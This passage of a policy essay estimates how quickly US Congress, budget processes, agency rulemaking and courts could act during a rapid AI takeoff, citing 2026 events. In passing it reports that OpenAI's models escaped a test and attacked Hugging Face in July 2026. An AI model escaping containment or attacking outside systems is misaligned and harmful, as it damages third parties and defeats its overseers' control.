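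The Commission's proposal had no rules specifically for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later. Legislators added these rules during negotiations, and they took effect in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models now have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The slow process let legislators fill a large gap in the proposal, but the new rules took effect almost three years after ChatGPT's release.

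| Law | First introduced or proposed | Signed or approved | Duties begin | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | March 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 | 10 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| California, counting from SB 1047 | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 23 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
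| US Take It Down Act, duties on websites | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 | 23 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 | 79 months |

The faster laws are mostly modest. The California and New York laws require companies to describe their precautions and report safety incidents, but neither gives officials a general power to halt a training run. A law strong enough to slow a takeoff would probably meet more resistance, so these totals may underestimate how long it would take to pass.

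### Congress in the autumn of 2026

Sudden warnings about AI tested Congress's response in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face.

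Members of Congress responded quickly, at least in public. On 9 September Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Congress returned from recess on 14 September. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators, and his House counterpart, Hakeem Jeffries, said lawmakers needed to "act urgently". But the House had only four legislative days left before members went home to campaign for an election seven weeks away.

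The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had already rejected an emergency session to regulate AI. He told CNN on 13 September that holding one would make the United States lose the race to China, which he called a threat to every American. He thought lawmakers should avoid panic, treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies, and meet the companies' leaders. Two days later he called fears that AI might wipe out humanity overstated. He said companies "can self-police" and could slow down without being told to, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump, who has the constitutional power to call Congress back, also opposed new restrictions. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

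There was no shortage of bills:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require safety plans, incident reports and independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also block state laws on AI development for three years.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control.
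- A bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" for powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

None of these bills had enough support to pass. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was working on another bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not published a text. His deputy, John Barrasso, said he saw no solution that was ready for a vote, and mentioned the tight timetable. Ted Cruz, the chair of the responsible committee, said the question was whether the parties could agree.

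On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried the fastest route in the Senate by asking for unanimous consent to advance a bill that would require a kill switch but leave companies in charge of using it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that an open-ended rule might cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. Kennedy had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably after it.

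The House's short schedule also pushed many other bills past the election, as Wu and Everett had predicted in *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026). The White House reached its own agreement with six technology executives within weeks, before the end of September, but nobody could enforce it. The executives signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

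### The election and the lame duck

On 3 November, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers. By 2 December the party had won at least 259 House seats, with recounts or runoffs still to settle three others (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Republicans had won at least 173. In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats and Republicans 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

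AI probably contributed to that result, though it is hard to say how much. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters can name several major factors, so the poll doesn't conflict with Wiblin's view that AI ranked about fourth or fifth.

Republicans had hoped to finish their agenda in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress takes over at noon on 3 January 2027. On 19 November the House adjourned for 11 days. Party leaders had just cancelled a vote because 14 Republicans were absent (Rosenberg, 2026, *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*). When members returned on 30 November, they had 12 scheduled days of work before finishing on 17 December (Caprariello, *GOP has days to tackle top priorities before Democrats take Congress*).

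Members already had to use those days to meet an 11 December deadline to keep the government open and to deal with a defence bill, a farm bill, nominations and a proposed ban on share trading by members, according to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026). The AI measure most likely to pass was a set of limits on chip exports to China, which members of both parties wanted to add to the defence bill. Johnson and Jeffries both supported the idea, and a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy had given it momentum. But the defence bill was itself in trouble. The House had passed a version in July, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed that month, according to The Rio Times' *What a Lame-Duck Congress Can Still Pass* (2026).

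Congress was no closer to passing broader AI rules. In early December members still disagreed about what a final bill should include and whether federal rules should override state ones. Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't accepted her changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

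Even a last-minute agreement would have left little time to overcome a veto. If Trump had received a bill on 17 December, he could have kept it until 29 December before vetoing it, leaving Congress five days over the new year to override him before its term ended.

### What the new majority can pass

With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republican votes to reach 60. Wiblin thinks they could probably get them for an AI bill, since several Republican senators, including Hawley and Kennedy, already want new rules.

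Overriding a veto would take 11 of the 44 Republican senators (a quarter) and about 31 House Republicans (just under a fifth), assuming every Democrat voted in favour and nobody was absent. Wiblin considers this very hard for a strong bill at current levels of concern. He thinks some narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft, might win 70 or more votes in the Senate.

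Trump was confident about his position after the election, telling an interviewer that his "total veto power" would force Democrats to negotiate with him (Boston 25 News, *Election 2026*, 2026). But he had earlier spoken in favour of kill switches, and Sanders told McQue that Trump might still be open to persuasion on AI safety (*Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026). A narrow law that Trump accepts could pass much sooner than a strict one that he opposes.

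AI legislation must also compete with other issues for legislators' time. The Democrats' plans for their first 100 days focus on the cost of living and on investigating the administration (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). Asked about the next two years, Jeffries warned that voters would be angry if Congress did nothing about affordability, healthcare or immigration (CBS News, *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*). AI wasn't on that list, though he had promised in September to make it a priority.

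The new majority hasn't decided who would write an AI bill. Responsibility is divided among committees that deal with security, energy, jobs and consumer protection. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to help write AI bills. The caucus also plans to investigate AI incidents quickly and report to Congress, which could shorten the time legislators take to notice a problem.

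### How much of the delay came from the calendar

The House's four remaining days before the election were enough for a bill that nearly everyone supports, so the short calendar alone does not explain why Congress passed nothing. The Take It Down Act, for example, needed only one day on the House floor.

Disagreement explains more of the delay than lack of time does. Johnson could have kept the House in Washington but chose not to, and his main reason was that regulation would help China. Kennedy's bill failed while the Senate was in session, because one senator objected. Members who did want a law disagreed about whether to test models, require a shutdown mechanism or ban superintelligence. The dispute over state laws was still unsettled nearly three months later, even though Congress had come back for several weeks.

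More time might still have helped. Negotiators can't easily settle details while their colleagues are campaigning in 50 states. Some of the disagreement also came from uncertainty about the technology, which Paul gave as a reason to study the technology first. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote about 750 reports for its committees before Congress closed it in the 1990s. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team that now does similar work is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

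The calendar mattered more after the election. Voters had chosen a majority that promised to regulate AI, but it had to wait 61 days to take its seats. From 3 January the main obstacle is the president's disagreement, though the calendar still matters because his term runs until January 2029. If Congress can't persuade Trump or override his veto, a dispute that began in September 2026 could last 28 months.

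A British government with a firm majority can pass a law quickly, even when Parliament is on a break. In April 2025 ministers recalled Parliament from its Easter break on a Saturday to pass a bill to stop the closure of a steelworks, and it passed both houses and became law that day. The Online Safety Act, which makes websites deal with illegal and harmful content, took much longer. It reached Parliament in March 2022, and its first major duties began three years later. A British government could probably pass an emergency AI law even during the shortest takeoff, if it wanted to and already knew what the law should require.

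### Adding the delay to the odds

The chance that a takeoff includes a federal election and the winners' arrival in office was (*D* − 2) / 24, where *D* is its length in months. If a new Congress then needs *L* months to bring a law into force, the chance becomes:

*chance of a law from a newly elected Congress = (D − 2 − L) / 24, between 0 and 1*

The Take It Down Act became law four and a half months after a new Congress first met. That is a fair estimate of how long a popular bill takes when members have already drafted it. The middle of the range for all laws is about 17 months.

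| Length of takeoff | New Congress in office | Law after 4.5 months | Law after 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 42% | 23% | 0% |
| 18 months | 67% | 48% | 0% |
| 24 months | 92% | 73% | 21% |
| 36 months | 100% | 100% | 71% |

The last column also roughly fits a popular law that gives companies a year to comply, such as the Take It Down Act, whose duties on websites began sixteen and a half months after the Congress that passed it first met. All the figures assume that voters notice the takeoff on its first day, that the new members agree on a bill and that the president signs it, though most bills never become law.

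The zeros apply only to a Congress elected after the takeoff begins. If a takeoff started on 1 July 2027, the Congress elected in 2026 would already be six months into its term. If it followed the usual pattern, it would have passed about a fifth of its laws by the end of a three-month takeoff and a little over half by the end of a twelve-month one.

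## Budgets and the writing of regulations

Congress can put off an ordinary AI bill indefinitely, but it has to fund the government every year. That gives supporters of AI rules a regular chance to attach those rules to a bill that almost has to pass. Even if they succeed, the new law may not bind any company for years, because an agency often has to hire staff and write detailed regulations first.

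### Eighteen months from plan to money

The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Planning for it begins about 18 months earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025). Agencies usually send their requests to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in September, 13 months before the money would arrive. OMB revises them, and the president then sends Congress a single proposal, which Congress doesn't have to follow. Congress writes 12 spending bills, which fund most agencies.

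| Step | Date for fiscal year 2028 |
|---|---|
| Agencies start planning | Spring 2026 |
| Agencies send requests to OMB | September 2026 |
| President's proposal due | 1 February 2027 |
| Target for Congress to agree on an overall budget plan | 15 April 2027 |
| Target for the House to pass its spending bills | 30 June 2027 |
| Fiscal year begins | 1 October 2027 |
| Congress usually finishes | December 2027 or March 2028 |

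Only 1 October is a hard deadline, because much of the government's existing funding expires the day before. Missing most of the other deadlines has no legal consequence. Congress has met the April target only four times since fiscal year 1986, when it first applied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* (2025).

On this timetable, agencies asked for their fiscal 2028 money about two months before METR published its study of Anthropic. An official who read the study and wanted to hire more people to test AI would normally ask for the money in September 2027 and get it in October 2028 at the earliest.

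The president can ask for extra money sooner after a major event. In November 2026, a technical fault grounded flights across the country. Within two weeks, the transportation secretary requested $50.1 billion to overhaul air traffic control, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Members of both parties were sceptical, and several senior ones demanded a briefing on the cause before approving anything. Members would probably want a similar briefing after an AI incident, but finding the cause might take longer because a private company would hold most of the evidence.

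### When Congress is late

Congress passed all its regular spending bills on time for only four of the 49 fiscal years from 1977 to 2025, most recently for 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025). When it is late, it usually passes a stopgap, called a continuing resolution, which funds the government at roughly the previous year's rate. Since fiscal 1998, stopgaps have covered an average of 118 days a year, and as many as 216.

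A stopgap spending law normally forbids agencies to start anything they had no money for the year before. Congress could therefore create an AI regulator and still leave it unable to hire anyone. To avoid this, Congress can write exceptions, called anomalies, into the stopgap, and an agency can sometimes use money left over from earlier years.

If a stopgap runs out before Congress replaces it, the affected agencies must stop most of their work, except for activities such as protecting life or property. Fiscal 2026 had three such gaps, totalling 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026). The first lasted 42 days and affected the whole government. The longest lasted 75 days and affected only the Department of Homeland Security. A shutdown during a takeoff could send the government's AI testers home unless officials decided that the testing protected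 life or property.

Fiscal 2027 began with another stopgap. The House approved it 370 to 48 on 1 September 2026 (Santaliz, 2026, *House clears government shutdown threat before midterms*), and President Trump signed it the next day. It expires on 11 December. By 30 November, none of the 12 regular appropriations bills had become law. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*.

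On 2 December negotiators were moving towards another stopgap, lasting into late March 2027. Their main dispute was over limits on military action against Iran, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*. The stopgap would leave the new Democratic majorities to settle most spending for a fiscal year already half over. Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate's spending committee, wanted a short extension to give her party more influence over the final bills, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

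### Attaching AI rules to bills that must pass

Trump could veto a standalone AI bill with few immediate consequences. Wiblin points out that vetoing a spending bill could shut down the government, and vetoing the annual defence bill could leave the military without a budget. Negotiators therefore use these bills to trade measures that couldn't pass alone.

Stopgap spending bills are particularly useful for making policy because the House rule against doing so in ordinary spending bills doesn't apply to them. The policy provisions in past stopgaps have ranged from a short paragraph to more than 200 pages. One stopgap for fiscal 1985 contained all of the Comprehensive Crime Control Act.

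Wiblin's main suggestion for such a deal is proper funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced AI. He considers it the likely home of any future federal AI regulator. More money would let CAISI hire testers, but it wouldn't oblige companies to let them examine unreleased models. Congress would also have to grant that power. If the next stopgap continues last year's funding, CAISI will need an exception to expand. That exception will compete with the White House's own requests, which include $2 billion more for NASA's Artemis moon programme and over $20 billion for submarines, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

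Conditions on federal money restrain agencies better than they restrain AI companies, which raise most of their money elsewhere. Congress could bar agencies from buying AI from developers that refuse testing, but a developer could give up those sales. The conditions can also expire quickly. The current stopgap funding law prevents OMB from changing the rules for federal grants, but only until 11 December, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

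A veto is still possible. In November 1995 President Clinton vetoed a stopgap funding bill because it would have raised premiums for Medicare, the health programme for older people. The government sent home about 800,000 workers, and funding resumed after five days. A president who cared enough about AI could veto a stopgap over an AI provision, and Democrats would then have to decide whether the provision was worth closing the agencies they wanted to strengthen.

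Another process, reconciliation, lets a simple majority in the Senate pass changes to taxes, some kinds of spending and the debt limit. It has taken about five months on average from the adoption of a budget plan to the president's signature or veto, and 27 days at the fastest. From January, Democrats could use it to fund an AI office without Republican votes, but Trump could still veto the bill. His administration had hoped to get $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through reconciliation, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular*. The administration will need Democratic votes for anything Congress hasn't passed by January.

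### The 2027 defence bill

By mid-October the Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill had cleared committee but gone no further (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Senator Tim Kaine later said that Congress would settle the policy bill and defence spending at the same time (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). In early December negotiators were considering putting the policy bill into the next stopgap spending bill. The policy bill had no final text, so its AI provisions were still undecided, and limits on chip exports to China remained the AI measure most likely to be added.

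A separate Senate draft on defence spending would give an extra $3 billion to a Pentagon autonomous systems group to develop and buy drones. That would expand the military's use of autonomous machines but would not regulate the companies that might cause a takeoff.

### The chance of a funding deadline

A new fiscal year starts twice as often as a House election is held. A randomly timed takeoff has a 25% chance of overlapping the start of a fiscal year if it lasts three months, 50% if it lasts six and 100% if it lasts twelve. Stopgap funding laws create further deadlines, mostly between October and March, but from fiscal 1998 to 2025 none expired between early May and the end of September. A four-month takeoff that began in mid-May could therefore end before Congress faced another funding deadline.

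A three-month takeoff that began on 1 July 2027 would end on the first day of the new fiscal year. Congress would have the most leverage in the last few weeks, while negotiating how to keep the government open.

### From a law to a binding rule

Congress often sets a general duty and leaves an agency to work out the details. An AI law might require developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities. An agency would then have to decide which models to cover, which tests to accept and what should happen when a model fails.

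A US federal agency would normally write regulations through notice-and-comment rulemaking. It drafts a rule, publishes the proposal for comment, and must answer the comments when it issues the final version. *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, notes that agencies can skip the proposal in certain circumstances to save time. The White House also reviews many important rules. This review is supposed to finish within 90 days, but informal discussions beforehand can add months. Once issued, a major rule usually takes effect after 60 days.

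An earlier report, GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), found that 16 rules took an average of about four years to complete, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO warned that its information was limited, and 16 rules are too few for a precise average.

Agencies differed widely. The Securities and Exchange Commission averaged about one year per rule, the Environmental Protection Agency five and a half and the Food and Drug Administration seven, according to a letter from Towns (2009) relaying GAO's findings to the White House. Each average covers only a handful of rules. The commission, an independent agency, did not have to go through the White House review that applied to the other two.

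Newer figures, published in 2016 by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, show that "economically significant" rules, generally those with effects of at least $100 million a year, took an average of 2.4 years to finish. The average was 3.4 years for those finished in 2015 and 3.8 years for those finished in 2016, as reported in Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*. It was 4.4 years when an agency asked the public whether and how to regulate before proposing a rule, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. An agency might well want that extra step for a technology it doesn't understand.

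Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) explains that Public Citizen starts timing a rule when it first appears on the government's published agenda, so any earlier work is missed. Public Citizen's averages also leave out rules that agencies never finished. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* argues that complaints about slow rulemaking rely on anecdotes. That is a fair criticism of citing single cases, such as the workplace rule on silica dust, which took more than 19 years, but it applies less to averages over many rules. A better reason for doubt is that agencies wrote most of these rules without the pressure of an emergency.

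Congress can press a slow agency by holding hearings, giving it more money or threatening to take money away, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018).

### A law signed in March 2027

Suppose Trump signs a spending bill on 31 March 2027, just before stopgap funding expires. One section requires independent tests of the most powerful AI models and assigns the rule to CAISI, which needs new staff to write it. Assume that hiring takes three months and that the rule takes effect 60 days after CAISI issues it.

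| Step | Earliest | Typical |
|---|---|---|
| Trump signs the law | 31 March 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| Money for new staff arrives | 31 March 2027, in the same law | Late January 2028, after a stopgap of average length |
| New staff start work | End of June 2027 | Late April 2028 |
| CAISI issues the final rule | End of March 2028 | September 2030 |
| The rule binds developers | End of May 2028 | November 2030 |

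In the earliest case, existing staff start drafting on the day Trump signs, and the rule takes one year, as the fastest rule in GAO's sample did. In the typical case, drafting starts only once the new staff are in place, and the rule takes 2.4 years, Public Citizen's average. If existing staff started immediately, a rule of average length would bind developers in October 2029. If drafting started only once the new staff were in place and took four years, GAO's average, the rule would not bind developers until mid-2032.

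If a twelve-month takeoff began in July 2027, the earliest rule would take effect about a month before it ended. A three-year takeoff starting then would end in July 2030, four months before the typical rule took effect. The typical rule would still be unfinished when Trump's successor took office in January 2029, and the new president's appointees could weaken or abandon it. Michael Tanglis, who led Public Citizen's study, warned that presidents might soon struggle to complete a major rule within a single term.

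If voters first have to elect a new Congress, these delays add to the two months before it takes office and the four and a half months that a popular bill might need to pass. Even if CAISI then matched the 14 months of the earliest case, the rule would bind developers before the end of a two-year takeoff starting at a random point in the election cycle only 15% of the time. For a three-year takeoff, the figure is 65%. At the typical pace, the rule could bind developers in time only if the takeoff lasted more than four years.

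Skipping the public proposal could bring the March 2027 rule into force that summer, if CAISI already had people who could write and enforce it. AI companies would probably challenge this shortcut in court. Congress could avoid the need for a rule by writing the testing duty into the law itself, effective the day Trump signs it. Members would then have to settle the technical details themselves and pass another law if new models made those details obsolete.

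## How long courts take to rule

Elections and budget deadlines come on set dates, but anyone with a legal claim can sue on any working day. A federal court can issue a temporary order within weeks, while a final ruling can take from two months to several years. The time depends mainly on how many facts the sides dispute and how many courts hear the case.

### The stages of a federal case

A federal case begins when a plaintiff files a complaint in a district court, which is a trial court. A plaintiff who needs urgent relief can request a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts up to 14 days, or a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. To get an injunction, the plaintiff has to show that it will probably win the case and that without the injunction it will probably suffer harm that money can't repair. The judge also weighs the harm to the other side and the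 public interest.

The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge refuses, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, a stage called discovery. The judge can then decide the case without a trial if nobody disputes the important facts. The loser can appeal, usually to three judges of a court of appeals, and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

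| Interval | Median |
|---|---|
| Filing to the end of a civil case in district court | 6.9 months |
| Filing to a civil trial | 33.7 months |
| Notice of appeal to the appeals court's decision | 11.5 months |
| Original filing to the appeals court's decision | 30.4 months |

The district court medians come from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026) and cover the year to June 2026. The appeal medians come from U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A* (2025), cover the year to September 2025, and exclude criminal and prisoners' appeals.

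The 6.9-month figure is a poor guide to a hard-fought case, because it includes many cases that the parties settle or drop. The figure was 22.5 months a year earlier, probably because the courts had just closed many old cases. Only 1,462 of the 355,243 civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025 ended during a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* (2025). That helps explain why the median time from filing to the end of an appeal is shorter than the median time from filing to the start of a trial. The wait for a trial varies by place, from 38.4 months in the Manhattan federal court to 66.4 in Washington, D.C.

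### The Supreme Court's year

The Supreme Court's term starts on the first Monday in October, and the justices release most of their decisions by mid-June, according to Ballotpedia's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The rest usually follow by early July. The justices hear arguments from October to April. They normally hear a case in the current term if they accept it by about mid-January, and in the next term if they accept it later.

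A short delay in accepting a case can therefore postpone the ruling by almost a year. If the justices accepted a case in early January 2027, they would probably rule by early July. If they accepted it in February, they would ordinarily not hear it before 4 October 2027 and might not rule until the end of June 2028. A twelve-month takeoff that began in July 2027 would be almost over by then.

Most cases never reach the Supreme Court, so appeals court rulings are often final. A losing party generally has 90 days to ask for review, and four of the nine justices must agree to grant it. The Court decided only 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to beSpacific's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026).

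The justices also handle emergency applications all year. A party applies to the justice responsible for its region, typically to suspend a lower court's order while an appeal continues. That justice can decide alone but usually refers important requests to the full Court, which needs five votes to grant one. The justices can act within days, mostly on written arguments alone. Their decision settles only what happens while the case continues. A three-month takeoff that began on 1 July 2027 would end three days before the new term opened, so an emergency application would be the most likely way for the Court to intervene.

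### Steel and tariffs

The Supreme Court can move much faster when a president's power is in question. On 8 April 1952, President Truman ordered the government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued the next day. A district judge issued an injunction on 30 April, and the court of appeals suspended it within hours. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, before the appeals court had decided it, and began hearing arguments on 12 May. It ruled against Truman on 2 June, 54 days after the companies sued. Everyone knew what Truman had done, so the judges had to decide only whether the law allowed it.

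The challenge to President Trump's tariffs raised a similar question but took almost six times as long. Trump had imposed tariffs on most imports under a law on national emergencies. On 14 April 2025, five businesses that relied on imports sued in the Court of International Trade, a specialist trial court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* records most of the steps below.

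| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2025 | The trade court refuses a temporary restraining order because it sees no immediate irreparable harm |
| 28 May 2025 | The trade court rules the tariffs unlawful and permanently bars them |
| 29 May 2025 | The appeals court suspends that order temporarily |
| 10 June 2025 | The appeals court extends the suspension until it decides the appeal |
| 29 August 2025 | The full appeals court agrees that the tariffs are unlawful |
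| 9 September 2025 | The Supreme Court accepts the case and agrees to hear it quickly |
| 5 November 2025 | The Supreme Court hears arguments |
| 20 February 2026 | The Supreme Court rules 6–3 that the law does not authorize tariffs |

The case took 312 days, or just over ten months, which is very fast for three levels of court. The appeals court decided it in three months, while patent and trademark appeals there typically take more than 20 months, according to Sterne Kessler's *2025 Federal Circuit IP Appeals Data and Trends*. The case could have ended sooner, because in June 2025 importers in a parallel case asked the Supreme Court to take up the question before the appeals court ruled. The Court refused to speed up its handling of that request, without giving a reason (*Order in Pending Case*, 2025), and accepted both cases in September.

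The suspensions kept the tariffs in force for almost nine months after the trade court ruled them unlawful. A court can't reverse nine months of AI research the way a government can refund a tariff.

### The New York Times and Anthropic

A case moves more slowly when the important facts are inside a company. On 27 December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles to train AI models. The paper sought damages and the destruction of models that incorporated its work. In March 2025, 15 months later, the judge allowed the main claims to go ahead. By then OpenAI had released its first reasoning model. At the Manhattan court's median pace, a case filed on the same day as the Times's would reach trial in March 2027.

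Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon moved faster at first. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

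Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later. Judge Lin delayed the order for a week to let the government appeal, so it could take effect 24 days after the company sued. Lin (2026) wrote that the order restored the situation that existed before the designation and did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. She gave final judgment for Anthropic on 27 August, 171 days after the suit began.

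Anthropic did worse in Washington, where it challenged a parallel designation under a different law. It went directly to the appeals court, which ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that the company might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This ruling also came quickly, less than seven months after the designation. The median for appeals against agency decisions is 13.7 months (U.S. Courts, 2025, *Table B-4C*).

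The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California judge's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the Washington ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using Claude.

Neither case is over. In October, the government's appeal in California was still open, and Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its challenge. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the Supreme Court accepted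 the dispute after mid-January 2027, it might not rule until June 2028, 28 months after the designation.

### Who can sue, and with what evidence

The steel companies had lost control of their mills, the importers were paying tariffs and Anthropic was losing business. Those injuries gave them standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. A plaintiff needs a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. Someone who merely feared that a company was building superintelligence too fast would probably not have standing, because the harm would be uncertain and no different from everyone else's.

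Even a past injury may not be enough to get a court to stop future conduct. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that a man whom Los Angeles police had choked during a traffic stop could seek damages, but not an order restricting chokeholds, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. Hugging Face could have a similar problem if it sued over the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. It could show damage, but to win an order limiting OpenAI's research, it would have to show that another attack on it was likely.

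A plaintiff also needs evidence, and much of the evidence of a takeoff would be secret. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by lawyers, journalists and others to a government surveillance programme because they couldn't show that officials were about to intercept their communications. Discovery can force a company to hand over internal records, but it often doesn't fully begin until the judge has refused to dismiss the case. If a company worked closely with the military, the government could also try to withhold evidence as a state secret.

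Plaintiffs seeking a preliminary injunction must also show that irreparable harm is likely. In a 2008 case about whether the Navy's sonar training harmed whales, the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of such harm isn't enough. It also gave great weight to the Navy's need to train. A plaintiff whose experts saw a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe might therefore lose, however terrible the catastrophe, especially if the government argued that slowing down would help China.

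An AI company would have a much easier case against a regulator. If an official ordered the company to stop training a model, it would have standing to sue that day, and the order would be its main evidence. Courts are therefore likely to act faster against a government that tries to slow AI than against a company that speeds it up. A state or federal government would be better placed than a member of the public to sue an AI company, if an existing law gave it grounds.

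A court order is only useful if the other side obeys it. Judges can fine or jail people for contempt, but the marshals who enforce their orders belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Truman returned the steel mills the day he lost in the Supreme Court, and anyone could see that he had. It would be harder to tell whether an AI company had stopped one line of research among thousands. The judge might have to appoint an outside expert to check, which would take more time.

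### Whether an injunction can hold things still

An early injunction can stop disputed conduct before a final ruling, but courts often suspend injunctions during an appeal. In the steel and tariff cases, appeals courts suspended the orders within a day, and the government continued its policy until the Supreme Court ruled. Three famous cases are too few to estimate how often early orders succeed, but they show that such an order doesn't always stop the conduct right away.

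A preliminary injunction is usually meant to preserve the existing state of affairs, but an AI company's normal business is to improve its models, so an order that let research continue as usual would also let the acceleration continue. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software would double about every eleven days at the start of an explosion, so it would double about twice before an order as fast as Anthropic's could take effect.

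A judge could instead forbid a particular step, such as using a new model to do AI research. That might work, but a mistaken order could cost the company a lot of money. Plaintiffs who win a preliminary injunction normally have to put up money to cover such losses. Anthropic argued that losing government business alone could cost it billions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). A halt to its research might cost more. Judges can set a low amount, and the federal government doesn't have to put up anything, but a private plaintiff would take a large financial risk if the judge required enough to cover the company's full losses.

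Injunctions are better suited to stopping a single government act. Before he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Hegseth also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. If a president tried to take control of an AI company during a takeoff, its position would be much like that of the steelmakers in 1952. A judge could block the order within weeks, but the government might already have the models by then.

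### The latest date to sue

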